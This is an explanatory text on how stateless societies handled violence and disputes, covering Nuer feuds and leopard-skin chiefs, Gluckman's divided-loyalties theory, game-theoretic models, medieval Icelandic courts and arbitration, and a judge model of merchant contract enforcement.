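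His story of the Leek tribe shows how a quarrel could grow. Men from two sections sang insulting songs about each other, and the fighting that followed killed a young man on each side. After more fighting, the losing sections moved across a river. The next year they returned to camp on the old side and drove off some of the winners' cattle when they left. Six of their girls went back to fetch milk vessels and were ambushed and killed. Nuer did not normally kill their own women, so the girls' people put a curse on any aristocrat from either side who settled among the other. The two sides kept a limited peace by moving apart.

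### The peace in the feud

The anthropologist Max Gluckman turned these observations into a general theory. In *The Peace in the Feud* (1955), he argued that the customs that first divide people also bring them back together. He pointed out that even a community of about a thousand people on a remote Pacific island has a complex social organisation. Its members belong to several overlapping groups, and this overlap keeps any one quarrel from splitting the whole community.

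Marriage is the clearest example of divided loyalties. A Nuer man had to marry outside his clan, so his in-laws always belonged to another one. If his cousin killed his wife's brother, he was supposed to side with his cousin, but he also had to keep visiting his wife's family, and his children had uncles there. He therefore had a strong reason to press for compensation. Men who lived away from their own lineage faced a similar problem, since a feud might set their relatives against their neighbors. If enough people were in this position, neither side could count on its full strength, and a mediator found allies on both sides.

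In an exchange with Glickman in *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, Okamura argued that Gluckman's point was about divided loyalties, which arise from kinship and marriage as well as from residence. The exchange turned partly on an easy misreading of Gluckman, that feuds stay small because relatives live far apart. On Okamura's reading, divided loyalties make it harder for a dispute to spread, particularly at the most local level, so the theory gives much less reason to expect fights between large sections to stay contained.

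Some of the Nuer evidence supports Gluckman's argument. People told Evans-Pritchard that a feud was unlikely between groups that had often intermarried, and the relatives who urged a dead man's family to accept cattle as compensation included some linked to him through women. But Gluckman's essay began as a radio lecture based on Evans-Pritchard's books, so the Nuer evidence is not an independent test of his argument.

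Elizabeth Colson's *Social Control and Vengeance in Plateau Tonga Society* (1953) describes a separate case. The Tonga, who live in what is now Zambia, trace descent through women, and members of each kin group live scattered among many villages. After a man from one group killed a man from another, people with ties to both were caught between their relatives and their neighbours, and their discomfort helped push the groups towards a settlement. Colonial courts punished the killer, but this did not settle the quarrel between the groups. The case is good evidence for the pressure that Gluckman described. It is less useful for judging whether that pressure would have been enough without the colonial government, because colonial rule made it hard for either side to go to war.

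Gluckman's theory is also imprecise. A Times Higher Education retrospective on his work sums it up as "divide and cohere" and notes that he left central terms such as conflict and cohesion to the reader's common sense. One can credit divided loyalties when a quarrel ends quickly and say there were too few of them when it lasts for years. A fair test has to measure the ties before looking at how the quarrels turned out.

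### The Nuer as a game

In *The preservation of order in stateless societies*, an essay first published in 1979, Bates (1983) analyzed the same evidence the way an economist might. He compared the Nuer problem to a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Bates opened with Evans-Pritchard's remark that settling a feud is like a game in which everyone knows the rules.

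Suppose two families have ten cattle each. A family that raids a peaceful neighbour takes six of its cattle. If both raid, each ends up with six, because some animals die and nobody looks after the rest. The table shows how many cattle your family has at the end.

| | The other family stays at home | The other family raids |
|---|---|---|
| Your family stays at home | 10 | 4 |
| Your family raids | 16 | 6 |

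Raiding is better in both columns, since 16 is more than 10 and 6 is more than 4. Both families therefore raid, and each ends up with six cattle instead of ten.

Now suppose that a raided family can recover its six cattle and take three more as compensation, and let q be the chance that it succeeds. A family that raids a peaceful neighbour will end up with 16 − 9q cattle on average. Peace is the better choice when this is less than 10, which happens when q is above two-thirds. The chance might be high among close neighbours, but it would be low between distant sections, where the same rule of compensation would not deter raids.

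The same calculation can include Gluckman's ties. If a raid also loses the raider goodwill among his in-laws worth three cattle, he can expect 13 − 9q from raiding, and he does better to keep the peace whenever q is above one-third. In this example, marriage ties make a fairly weak threat of retaliation enough to prevent a raid.

Evans-Pritchard knew of no case in which a Nuer had taken a cow from someone in his own tribe out of simple greed. A man who took a cow within the tribe always claimed that somebody owed it to him. But Nuer readily stole from neighbouring tribes, to whom they did not have to pay compensation. Deterrence would explain this pattern, but so would a sense of obligation to one's own tribe.

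The game explains raids for profit better than killings. Many Nuer fights began with an insult, or with a dance ornament borrowed without asking. A man who expects disgrace if he backs down may fight even when he knows he will lose cattle by it. The model also treats each family as a single decision-maker, which leaves out the arguments between close relatives and in-laws that Gluckman considered so important. Bates's later paper *Organizing Violence* adds a specialist in violence to a model of a stateless society and examines when that person would protect property instead of plundering it. The leopard-skin chief was not a specialist of this kind, because he had no force to use.

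### Did people behave as the model says?

Bates and Gluckman both relied on Evans-Pritchard's account of how the Nuer took sides. Emrys Peters, whose work on Bedouin feuds Gluckman had admired, came to doubt that such accounts describe what people do. His *Some Structural Aspects of the Feud among the Camel-Herding Bedouin of Cyrenaica* (1967) describes herders in eastern Libya who explained their alliances by genealogy, much as the Nuer did. In practice, groups that were close on the family tree often competed for the same land and water. They looked for allies further away, often through marriage, and did not reliably unite with their nearest relatives against outsiders. Peters concluded that the genealogy was how the Bedouin made sense of their relations, and that it was a poor guide to who would fight whom.

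His evidence also poses a problem for Gluckman, who tends to treat marriage ties as already in place when a quarrel starts. If groups choose marriages to suit their alliances, they will have many ties to their friends and few to their enemies, where ties are needed to make peace.

*The Nuer* itself contains similar exceptions. When the Yol and Wangkac sections of the Gaajok tribe went to war, Yol won with help from a different tribe, the Gaagwang. According to the model, Yol and Wangkac should have united against outsiders. Evans-Pritchard explained that the Gaagwang had grown so close to the Gaajok that the two were almost one tribe. That may be true, but nearly any alliance could be made to fit the model this way. He did warn that political life was "confused and conflicting" and did not always follow people's stated values.

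*Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars*, by the historian Douglas Johnson, describes larger departures from the simple lineage model along the Sobat and Zaraf rivers. After conquering Dinka land in the nineteenth century, some Nuer groups there absorbed many Dinka individuals and formed kinship ties with Dinka communities. They came to have closer relations with those neighbours than with more distant Nuer relatives. This is evidence against the simple lineage model, but it supports Gluckman fairly well, because the new kinship ties seem to have softened the hostility one would expect from the family tree.

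The nested family tree is best treated as a set of claims that people could make on one another. A man could remind his cousin of his duty to help, but the cousin might find a reason not to come. We cannot tell from a single ethnography how often cousins came.

### Comparing feuds across many societies

Keith and Charlotte Otterbein's *An Eye for an Eye, a Tooth for a Tooth* (1965) compared fifty societies and found more feuding where married couples lived with the husband's relatives and where men could have several wives. Both customs tend to keep brothers and half-brothers together, ready to defend one another. Feuding was not clearly less common in societies with a more centralised government. Having a ruler apparently reduced feuding only when the ruler tried to stop it.

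The result about brothers fits Gluckman's theory better than it first appears to. When brothers live together, their closest relatives are also their neighbours and their allies in a fight, so few of them have divided loyalties. Among the Tonga, whose kin groups lived scattered, a quarrel between groups divided people in the same village. Gluckman's theory predicts more trouble where brothers live together than where kin are scattered.

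In *Blood Feuds* (1992), Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton used a standard worldwide sample of societies to study variation in whether custom allowed a victim's relatives to take revenge. Custom allowed it in many societies, which makes the Nuer seem less exceptional. Although the right to revenge was very strong among the Nuer, avengers tried only occasionally to use it.

Studies of this kind have to give each society a single label, and the choice can matter a great deal. *Political and Psychological Correlates of Conflict Management*, another cross-cultural study, separates procedures that need a third party, such as mediation and arbitration, from those the two sides manage alone, such as negotiation, coercion and avoidance. A Nuer killing could involve nearly all of these, since the killer hid, his enemies threatened him and a chief mediated. What happened next depended on the distance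 between the two sides. A society that settled killings quickly within villages but hardly ever between large sections would still get only one label.

### Lineages and conflict in modern Africa

*Segmentary Lineage Organization and Conflict in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Moscona, Nunn and Robinson, 2020) is the most careful statistical test of whether groups with segmentary lineages have more conflict than other groups. It builds on anthropologists' claim about the Nuer, the Somali, the Tiv and others that small disputes grow because distant relatives have a duty to join in.

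No existing database recorded which societies had segmentary lineages, so they went back to published ethnographies, mainly a series that appeared between the 1940s and the 1970s. A group counted as a segmentary lineage society only if it met three conditions:

- People traced descent through one line only, and knew how they were related to other branches.
- The branches shaped administration and political loyalty, and no central authority existed entirely apart from them.
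- Closer relatives lived closer together.

They put a group in the comparison set if there was direct evidence against any one condition, and left it out if the evidence was missing. This gave 145 ethnic groups, 74 with segmentary lineages and 71 without, which together made up about 38 per cent of the population of sub-Saharan Africa. As a check, they compared their coding with other scholars' classifications of 42 groups, and it matched the majority view every time.

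Moscona and colleagues measured conflict using a database of politically violent events in Africa from 1997 to 2014. They counted deadly incidents, deaths, and months with at least one deadly incident, both for all conflicts together and separately for civil wars, other conflicts, and local fights in which both sides probably came from the same village or ethnic group. Segmentary lineage societies had significantly more conflict on all twelve measures. Before any adjustment, they tended to have two to three times as much. After adjusting for country, geography and history, the researchers estimated that these societies had roughly twice as many incidents.

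Groups with segmentary lineages might differ from other groups in other ways that cause violence. To account for this, the researchers found 68 pairs of neighbouring groups in which only one had segmentary lineages. They divided the land into ten-kilometre squares and compared squares near the border between each pair. Land and climate usually change gradually over a few kilometres, whereas social organisation changes abruptly at the border. A sudden jump in conflict at the border is therefore more likely to come from social organisation, or from something else that changes at the same place.

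The researchers found the jump. Survey data on where people live confirmed that identity still changed sharply at the ethnic borders on the mid-century map. The two kinds of society also looked alike on almost all the other characteristics the researchers checked, including reliance on herding. They found no similar jump between neighbours that had the same type of lineage system but differed in some other respect.

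They then looked at how the conflicts developed:

- *Retaliation.* Segmentary lineage societies had more conflict of every kind, but the difference was significantly larger for attacks that answered an earlier attack.
- *Size.* The link grew stronger as the number of deaths rose.
- *Duration.* Existing conflicts lasted considerably longer. The effect on whether a new conflict began was much smaller and often not statistically significant.

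This looks much like the escalation that the older ethnographies described. People in these societies do not seem to start many more fights, but once a fight has begun, more of their relatives join and it is harder to stop. The researchers also tested whether poverty, poor public services, a lack of insurance against hard times or exclusion from national power could explain the results, and found no evidence for any of these explanations.

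The findings count against the strongest version of Peters's criticism. The coding came from the kind of ethnographies that critics say record ideals rather than conduct. If those ideals had no influence on conduct, it would be strange for them to predict fighting half a century later. To produce this pattern, appeals to kinship need only bring out somewhat more fighters than appeals to an age group or a village headman.

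### How much of this contradicts Gluckman?

If Gluckman meant that lineage societies are unusually good at containing conflict, the evidence is against him. In his theory, people with ties to both sides press for an early end, yet conflicts in these societies last longer. The measure of local fighting, which is the closest to his subject, is also evidence against that claim.

The result is easier to reconcile with Gluckman's account of why people make peace. He thought that divided loyalties restrained a quarrel, and the third condition in the coding, that close relatives live near each other, probably makes loyalties less divided. The second condition has a similar effect because it gives the same relatives a political role. Moscona and colleagues mention the Tonga, whom Colson studied, as an example of the contrasting type of society, in which kin do not form closed groups. One of the best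 cases for Gluckman's theory therefore comes from a type of society that was more peaceful in their data. A direct test would require measuring how many marriages joined the two sides of each quarrel, which no one in this debate has done.

The Nuer fit neither explanation neatly. Moscona and colleagues describe them as strictly organized by segmentary lineage, but Evans-Pritchard wrote that Nuer lineages were dispersed and that no village belonged to a single lineage. The Nuer seem to have had both strong duties to kin and many ties across lineages, which may be why he could find quick settlements in one place and endless feuds in another.

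Only some groups in the comparison set had kings, though the condition about central authority makes kings more likely there, so the comparison is not between societies with and without a state either. The researchers adjusted for how centralised each society had been, because it was the only historical characteristic on which the two sets clearly differed. The adjustment helps, but it cannot show how lineage societies would have compared with their neighbours if none of them had ever had a ruler.

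A database of political violence also leaves out most private killings, and it doesn't include quarrels settled by paying cattle. If mediators settle nine killings out of ten and the tenth starts a war, the database records only the war. It also rarely records the fighters' ethnicity, so the researchers had to assign each incident to the group on whose traditional land it took place. Fighting on Nuer land between an army and a rebel group from elsewhere could therefore add to the Nuer total.

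Above all, every group in the study now lives under a modern state or among the remains of one, and this changes what a lineage is useful for. In Somalia in the 1980s, President Siad Barre recruited support through clans, and his opponents organised through theirs. In eastern Congo, the Rega, a people with segmentary lineages, formed a militia called the Raia Mutomboki to defend themselves against a Rwandan rebel force. They seem to have mobilised quickly because the lineages were already there. Leopard-skin chiefs did not have to settle conflicts over control of a government or with an army that threatened a whole region. Cattle can compensate a family for a death, but custom sets no compensation for control of a government. Fighters in these conflicts also have much deadlier weapons than spears.

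## How did medieval Iceland settle disputes?

Unlike the Nuer, who had mediators but no courts, medieval Icelanders had courts, judges and an unusually detailed body of law, but no official was responsible for carrying out sentences. Norse settlers began to arrive on the uninhabited island around 870. From about 930 until 1262, when Icelanders began to accept the rule of the king of Norway, they had no ruler. Historians call this period the Commonwealth or the Free State.

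### Chieftains and assemblies

Chieftains called *goðar* (singular *goði*) supported their followers in disputes and named judges to the courts. A chieftaincy was private property. Its owner could sell it, give it away or leave it to an heir (Gogłoza, 2018, *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*). A chieftaincy did not come with a territory. Each farmer chose a chieftain, usually from his own quarter of the country, and could leave him for another by declaring the change in front of witnesses. The chieftains therefore competed for followers with feasts, gifts and promises of help, and one who attracted too few might have to sell his position.

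Thirteen local assemblies met each spring, each led by three chieftains. The Althing, or general assembly, met in the summer, and every chieftain had to attend with at least a ninth of his followers. Its Law Council made new law. The lawspeaker, the country's only public official, presided over the council, recited the law aloud and answered questions about it, but he could not enforce it.

Disputes went to three kinds of court, each with thirty-six judges. The chieftains picked the judges for the occasion from their followers. A boy of twelve could serve if he was free, had a settled home and spoke Norse. Icelanders added the Fifth Court around 1005 because the older courts could deadlock.

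| Court | Where it sat | Main business | Votes needed for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local courts | Spring assemblies | Offences that carried a fine | At least 31 of 36 |
| Four quarter courts | Althing | Killings, serious wounds and other cases that could end in outlawry | At least 31 of 36 |
| Fifth Court | Althing | Deadlocked cases, perjury, bribery and helping outlaws | Simple majority |

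The lightest penalties were fines. *Lesser outlawry* meant three years' exile, while *full outlawry* lasted for life and usually barred the outlaw from leaving the country.

### From a wound to a sentence

Gogłoza (2020), in *Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth*, reconstructs the procedure from *Grágás*, the surviving collections of Commonwealth law. If one farmer wounded another in a quarrel over grazing, the wounded man had until the third sunrise to announce the attack to the five nearest householders who had taken no part in it. He and any companions who had been with him could lawfully take revenge until the next Althing opened. Someone who had not seen the attack had only twenty-four hours to avenge him.

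If the victim died, the killer had to announce it within twelve hours by going to the first house where he would be safe from the dead man's relatives and telling an adult there what he had done and where the body lay. He also had to protect the body from birds and animals. If he did this, he had committed an open killing (*víg*), but if he kept quiet, he had committed murder (*morð*) and could no longer plead self-defence.

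David Friedman's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), an economic study of Iceland, emphasises that Icelanders classed a killing as murder if the killer had not owned up to it. Neighbours could check this more easily than modern courts can establish the intent that separates murder from lesser homicide. A killer who owned up could hope to settle for compensation, whereas a murderer faced outlawry if anyone found him out. If outlawry was four times as bad for him as paying compensation, hiding the body made sense only when the chance of discovery was below one in four. The rule therefore gave most killers a reason to confess. Intent mattered very little in Icelandic law, because *Grágás* laid down that "there shall be no accidents", with a few exceptions such as minor injuries in wrestling.

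A case then needed a plaintiff. For a killing, this was the dead man's adult son, then his father, then his brothers. If no relative could act, the victim's chieftain could sue, and if he did not, any free man of age could. The Nuer had no equivalent of this last step.

The plaintiff summoned his opponent at the man's home, or as near to it as he safely could, in front of at least two witnesses. For a case at the Althing, he had to do this at least a month beforehand. The summons named the offence, the penalty and the court. At the Althing, the plaintiff repeated the charge aloud at the Law Rock while the lawspeaker and most of the chieftains were there. A man accused of a killing or of inflicting a serious wound could not attend the assembly, so he had to hand his defence to somebody else.

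The court probably sat after midnight, in the light northern summer. When the plaintiff named his witnesses, he recited a statement to them, which they repeated in court instead of describing events in their own words. Anyone who left out or added words that mattered to the case had given false testimony and faced three years' exile. Where there were no witnesses, a panel of neighbours said whether they believed the accused was guilty. The panel had five members if the case could end in a fine, nine if it could end in outlawry, and twelve if it involved theft or witchcraft or if a chieftain was a party.

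Six of the thirty-six judges could block a verdict in the local and quarter courts. The disagreeing judges first tried to persuade each other. If neither group gave way, each announced its own verdict, and the parties appealed to a higher court, which fined the judges it found to be wrong three marks each. In the Fifth Court, a majority decided an appeal, and the judges drew lots if the votes were tied.

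A plaintiff who won his case had to enforce the sentence himself and make sure that the outlaw's relatives and friends did not shelter him. In *Hrafnkels saga*, someone tells a successful plaintiff that his lawsuit has gained him only the right to call his opponent an outlaw. Miller (1983) quotes the remark in *Choosing the Avenger* to show how hard outlawry was to enforce.

The law also required a killer's relatives, out to fourth cousins, to pay the dead man's relatives of the same degree, so the killer's brother paid the victim's brother. It listed no such payment from the killer himself. Miller thinks this is because his counterpart, the victim, was dead, and doubts that the relatives let the killer off so lightly in practice. The arrangement spread the cost and gave a violent man's cousins a reason to restrain him.

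### How far to trust the law books and the sagas

This account relies on manuscripts of *Grágás* from about 1260 to 1280, when Icelanders were coming under Norwegian rule and expected new laws from the king. Some historians suspect that the scribes included rules they hoped he would adopt, so *Grágás* may describe a tidier system than anyone had used.

The sagas show the law in action, but they too are imperfect evidence. Andersson and Miller, a literary historian and a legal historian who argue for reading the sagas as historical documents, count some three dozen family sagas. Most date from the thirteenth century and describe events between roughly 900 and 1050. Their court procedure is much simpler than that in *Grágás*, either because the law later grew more complicated or perhaps because the writers left out the dull parts. Occasionally the sagas suggest that people ignored a rule. A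 litigant could bring no more than ten supporters to court, for example, but men in the sagas regularly bring far more without penalty.

Miller (2024) argues in *Grágás and the Legal Culture of Commonwealth Iceland* that the laws and sagas often help to explain each other. Reading them together is useful for working out what a rule meant, but it provides weaker evidence about the tenth century, because a thirteenth-century saga author would naturally have described the past using the law he knew.

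A second group, the contemporary sagas, covers events from about 1120 onwards and was written by people who lived much closer to those events. These sagas are better evidence for how chieftains behaved, but many describe a time when a few men already held most of the power. *Violence in Medieval Iceland* adds that saga feuds mostly involve wealthy farmers and chieftains, the only people who could afford a long conflict, and that the country was less violent than the storytellers imply. The sources therefore contain far more evidence about disputes between powerful men than about the quarrels of poor farmers, which matters for Friedman's argument.

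### Selling a claim

Victims had to enforce their own judgments, but Friedman argues that weak victims could still get something by transferring their claims to someone else. For example, an old man whose only son has been killed might have a claim to compensation of 40 cows but perhaps a 5 per cent chance of collecting it, so the claim is worth 2 cows to him. To a chieftain with a 60 per cent chance of collecting and costs of 10 cows, the same claim is worth 14. Any price between 2 and 14 cows leaves them both better off. After the sale, the killer can expect to pay 24 cows instead of 2.

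In this example the killer's expected payment does not depend on how the old man and the chieftain divide the money. This matters for the argument because the old man probably got a poor deal. Gogłoza finds that the stronger party almost always dictated the terms, and Miller's evidence includes people who gave up their claims under violent pressure. A buyer might also be a friend of the killer and accept a small payment from him. To discourage this, the law required the agreement to specify whether the buyer could settle out of court, and a buyer who failed to prosecute without good reason faced three years' exile. But someone would have had to enforce that penalty too, perhaps against a chieftain.

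A market in claims does not help if the wrongdoer is too strong for any buyer. Friedman argued that a man who resisted a judgment by force would keep making more enemies. Men enforcing a sentence of outlawry were within their rights, so if the outlaw's friends wounded one of them, he had a new claim and brought his own relatives and chieftain into the dispute. In a Nuer feud, each death gave the other side a reason to retaliate, but in Iceland the judgment settled which side was in the wrong, much as the third party does in Hadfield and Weingast's model. Violence by the outlaw's side therefore increased what it owed, and friends who foresaw this had good reason to abandon him early.

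This works only if people choose sides according to who is legally in the right. Sigurðsson's *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* gives a reason to doubt that they did. A chieftain's duty to support his followers came before the merits of the case. If he refused one follower, the others would wonder whether he would help them, and they were free to leave. Competition among chieftains, which Friedman's admirers treat as a protection for farmers, therefore pushed chieftains to back followers who were in the wrong.

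Friedman also estimated that the compensation for killing an ordinary man equalled about twelve years' wages, but the figure is rough. Gogłoza notes that most labourers worked for food and lodging and could ask for wages only in limited circumstances, so there was no ordinary yearly wage to use as a measure. People also paid their debts in silver, woollen cloth, cattle and other goods. According to Sigurðsson, settlements followed no clear standard rates, and the sum depended partly on how much prestige the parties had at stake. The estimate is best taken as a sign that compensation for an ordinary man's death was high, not as evidence of how often killers paid it.

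### Why powerful men arbitrated

Sigurðsson concludes that arbitration, not the courts, settled almost all major disputes in the Commonwealth. The sagas often mention people preparing cases for court but less often describe a court dealing with one. A chieftain who won a judgment against an equally powerful chieftain still had to enforce it. Chieftains therefore used lawsuits mainly to put pressure on their opponents.

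Iceland even changed its religion through arbitration. At the Althing in 999 or 1000, Christians and heathens each declared that they would no longer live under the same law as the other. They agreed to let the lawspeaker Thorgeir, who was still a heathen, decide for everybody. He considered the matter for a day and a night and got both sides to pledge to accept his ruling. He then announced that all Icelanders should be Christian, but that the old laws would still allow people to eat horsemeat and abandon unwanted infants.

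Most disputes began on a small scale. A farmer who quarrelled with another chieftain's follower went to his own chieftain, who took over the case. Mediators then tried to arrange a truce and persuade the two chieftains to accept arbitration. In small disputes the mediators were usually farmers with friends on both sides, as Gluckman's theory would predict. Chieftains and bishops mediated only in larger disputes.

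The two sides shook hands on the arbitration, and each usually named the same number of arbitrators. If two arbitrators could not agree, they drew lots to decide whose ruling would stand, or passed the case to a third man. Arbitrators followed no rules of evidence. They normally compared the harm each side had done and awarded compensation for the difference. They could impose outlawry, or take away land or a chieftaincy, only if the parties had agreed to this beforehand, so nobody who entered arbitration risked losing everything.

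In the cases that Sigurðsson studied, chieftains took part in about three-quarters of the arbitrations, churchmen in a quarter and ordinary householders in a fifth. The shares add up to more than 100% because some panels were mixed. The arbitrators were normally at least as powerful as the disputants, and many were their friends or relatives. An arbitrator had some reason to be moderate, since one of the disputants might later arbitrate a dispute of his own. The losing side risked making a powerful enemy if it rejected the award.

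Sigurðsson uses five family sagas and a larger group of contemporary sagas. The finding is probably reliable for chieftains, because these texts are mostly about their quarrels, but it is much less informative about farmers who fined each other at a spring assembly.

### Hvamm-Sturla and the 240 cows

The quarrel between two chieftains, Einar Thorgilsson and Hvamm-Sturla, lasted about fourteen years and shows how little a court sentence could achieve. Around 1157 Einar's sister had a child, and Einar accused an in-law of Sturla's of being the father. The man denied it and carried a hot iron to prove his innocence. The bishop in charge of the ordeal found in his favour and fined Einar, who did not pay. Einar later discovered that the man was the father and that Sturla had known.

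Einar took the matter to the Althing, and Sturla brought a case of his own over the unpaid fine. The courts sentenced both men to three years' exile, but the dispute continued. Each man seized the other's property, and the following year Einar looted and burned Sturla's farm on his way to the Althing. The bishop arbitrated again, but Sturla was dissatisfied with the result. In 1171 the two chieftains fought a battle, which Einar lost. They reconciled a year later, after Jón Loptsson and Gizurr Hallsson, the two most powerful chieftains in Iceland, gave a new ruling.

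Sturla's next famous dispute began around 1180, when the wife of another chieftain, Páll Sölvason, tried to gouge out one of Sturla's eyes but wounded his face instead. Mediators persuaded Páll to grant Sturla *self-judgment*, the right to set the terms of the settlement himself. A man who granted it acknowledged his opponent's power and often signalled that he wanted friendship. In return, his opponent was customarily expected to ask for little. Sturla, however, asked for 240 hundreds, the value of 240 cows.

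Páll refused to pay and turned to Jón Loptsson. Jón held no office that allowed him to overrule Sturla, who had been given the right to set the payment. But once Jón took up the case, Sturla could no longer collect the money by force without fighting the most powerful man in the country. Jón also made it easier for Sturla to back down by giving him gifts, inviting him to a church festival at his home, and offering to raise Sturla's son Snorri as a foster son. Miller quotes a saying from *Laxdæla saga* that the lesser man always fosters the other's child. If people took that seriously, the offer was a considerable compliment to Sturla. Sturla accepted 30 hundreds, an eighth of what he had demanded.

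A Nuer leopard-skin chief could succeed only when both sides already wanted to settle, but Jón could change what they wanted by making refusal damaging and agreement attractive. This power also made the system less fair. Páll had a better chance of a moderate settlement because the most powerful man in Iceland was willing to help him, and a farmer in the same position could not have counted on such help.

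### Goodwill or self-interest?

In *Viking Age Iceland*, Byock gives a more peaceful picture of feud, as a public matter that people discussed at the assemblies and steered towards compromise. Small groups might kill a few opponents, but large gatherings usually found a settlement. One of his examples is the quarrel between the chieftains Thorgils Oddason and Haflidi Másson. Thorgils had maimed Haflidi at the Althing while they were discussing terms. In 1121 Haflidi came to the Althing with 1,440 men and Thorgils with 940. If the saga's numbers are right, these were very large forces for a country of about 60,000 people.

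A mediator named Ketil, who later became a bishop, told Haflidi about a dispute of his own in which he had given up his demand for full justice and settled. Haflidi agreed to arbitration soon afterwards. Haflidi could set any fine, but the two sides had agreed beforehand that he could not demand Thorgils's outlawry, chieftaincy or land. Thorgils paid the fine and also gave Haflidi five horses, a gold ring and a cloak. According to the saga, the two men supported each other in important cases for the rest of their lives. Byock thinks the settlement reflects a code that made it honourable to put order before strict justice.

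Miller is less confident that social ties kept the peace. He accepts that Icelanders arranged marriages between hostile families hoping to prevent violence, much as Gluckman's theory suggests, but thinks the marriages may have rarely or never prevented it. In one saga, Styr fights for his cousins against his own son-in-law and kills one of the son-in-law's followers. He then changes sides and kills one of his cousins' followers to make things even. Miller also finds that avengers often attacked someone other than the killer, such as his companions, the best man in his family, or somebody who had laughed at an insult.

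Sigurðsson thinks that both historians give too much credit to benevolent mediators. People often mediated because they had obligations to both sides and could not support either. He also rejects the claim that mediation was dangerous, because he thinks it relies on mistaking chieftains who took up farmers' cases for mediators, when they were parties to the disputes with their own prestige to protect. Miller names Jón Loptsson among the men who gained status through mediation, but Sigurðsson calls him an arbitrator. Part of this disagreement is about labels. The rest is about whether disputes were settled mainly through goodwill or power, and Sturla's 240 cows are hard to explain by goodwill.

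The contrast between courts and arbitration can also be overstated. *Dispute Resolution in the Sagas* (1984) objects to classifying settlements as in or out of court, since private agreements also had legal consequences such as fines and banishment. A plaintiff might bring a lawsuit mainly to get a better settlement. This is consistent with a version of Friedman's argument, in which the threat of outlawry pushed people to negotiate even if courts seldom finished a case. How seriously an opponent took that threat would still have depended on which chieftain backed it.

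### Who had no standing

Libertarian writers have used Friedman's study to portray Iceland as a society of free farmers who chose their protectors as customers choose a firm. Gogłoza objects that such farmers were a minority. A medieval chronicle counts 4,560 farmers with full rights at the beginning of the twelfth century. They made up less than 8 per cent of the population of about 60,000. This percentage somewhat exaggerates the exclusion, because the population figure includes children and the farmers' own families. Still, many people could not meet the property requirement, which was at least one cow free of debt, or something of equal value, for every member of the household.

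People who neither owned nor rented land had to join another household as servants, under year-long agreements. They could not choose a chieftain and counted as followers of their master's chieftain. They normally took no part in assemblies or neighbours' panels unless their master sent one of them as his substitute. A servant with a grievance against his master would therefore have had to seek help from a chieftain the master had chosen.

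Tenant farmers could legally choose their chieftain, but historians disagree about how freely they could do so. The archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson believes there were about 2,500 leased farms in the twelfth century, and that tenants depended so heavily on their landlords that their political freedom was only technical. Sigurðsson puts tenants at no more than a quarter of farmers, even in the thirteenth century, and thinks they were fairly independent. If Vésteinsson is right, competition between chieftains protected even fewer people than the chronicle's figure suggests.

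Women generally had to hand their claims over to a man. Widows, and unmarried women over twenty, kept control of cases about assault and minor injuries, but a man from the household had to represent them in court. A woman could still press a man to act. In *Eyrbyggja saga*, a widow named Thorgerd carries her dead husband's head to the man she wants to take up the case.

Slaves had still less protection. Thralls whom Icelanders had captured abroad or bought were slaves for life, as were their descendants, unless they bought their freedom or their owner released them. This form of slavery probably disappeared by the middle of the eleventh century, but debt slavery lasted throughout the Commonwealth. A debt slave could own property, receive some compensation for injuries and lawfully avenge his wife's killing, but he had no political rights. The law could require an adult too poor to support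 his parents to sell himself to a relative who could support them.

This system did not protect able-bodied people who had no household. A court could sentence them to full outlawry for having no fixed home, and even without a sentence others could drive them away, castrate them or kill them without liability. Vagrants had no claim to transfer, so they were an exception to Friedman's statement that an attack on even the poorest victim could lead to punishment because the victim could transfer his claim.

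## Did medieval merchants enforce contracts without the state?

An Icelander who won a lawsuit knew where his opponent lived, but a medieval merchant often didn't know where to find someone who had cheated him. At a trade fair he might pay for cloth after looking at a sample and discover weeks later that the rest was of poor quality. By then the seller could be on the other side of the Alps, under a ruler with no interest in the matter, and the two might never meet again. Economists have proposed several ways merchants could have dealt with this problem without a state, and historians have disputed all of them.

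### A judge without police

Community enforcement is easiest when people know who has cheated. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) begins with a model in which traders lack this knowledge, because nobody meets the same partner twice or hears about other people's deals. A trader's conduct also cannot affect anyone he will meet later, even indirectly. This rules out the spreading retaliation that Kandori studied, so everybody cheats at every opportunity.

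Telling every trader about every deal would solve the problem, but at great expense in a large community. Milgrom and colleagues show that a judge with no police can solve it with much less information. Each deal has six steps:

1. Before trading, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether his partner has an unpaid judgment on record. Both partners learn who asked and what the judge answered.
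2. The two trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A victim can complain to the judge at his own expense, but only if he asked about his partner beforehand.
4. The judge investigates and awards damages if the complaint is true.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. If he does not pay, the judge puts the unpaid judgment on record.

Two traders deal honestly with each other if each has asked whether the other has an unpaid judgment and neither has one. Otherwise both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade. A trader who cheats but pays the judgment against him keeps a clean record.

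Suppose an honest deal earns each side 10. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets 25, and the partner loses 15. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Asking the judge costs 2 and complaining costs 5. The judge awards the victim 16, but raising that sum far from home costs the cheat 20. A trader in good standing earns 8 per deal after paying to ask. If he values each deal at 0.9 times the one before it, his future trade is worth 8 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 72.

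It is easiest to work backwards from the last decision:

- *Paying.* The cheat can pay 20 and keep future trade worth 72, so he pays.
- *Complaining.* The victim expects the cheat to pay, so he spends 5 to recover 16. A false complaint would cost 5 and win nothing, because the judge in the model always discovers the truth.
- *Dealing honestly.* Cheating brings in 25 but leads to a payment that costs 20. The remaining 5 is less than the 10 from an honest deal.
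- *Asking.* A trader who does not ask cannot complain, and his partner will not deal honestly with him. It is worth paying 2 for a deal that earns 10.

More generally, let h be the profit from an honest deal, a the cheat's gain, q the cost of asking and c the cost of complaining. If J is the award and f(J) is what it costs the cheat to pay it, the system works when

a − h ≤ f(J) ≤ (h − q)·δ/(1 − δ), and J ≥ c.

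The award must be large enough to deter cheating and make a complaint worthwhile, but small enough that the cheat would rather pay than give up trading. The honesty condition sets the upper limit, with the judge's fee deducted from future profits.

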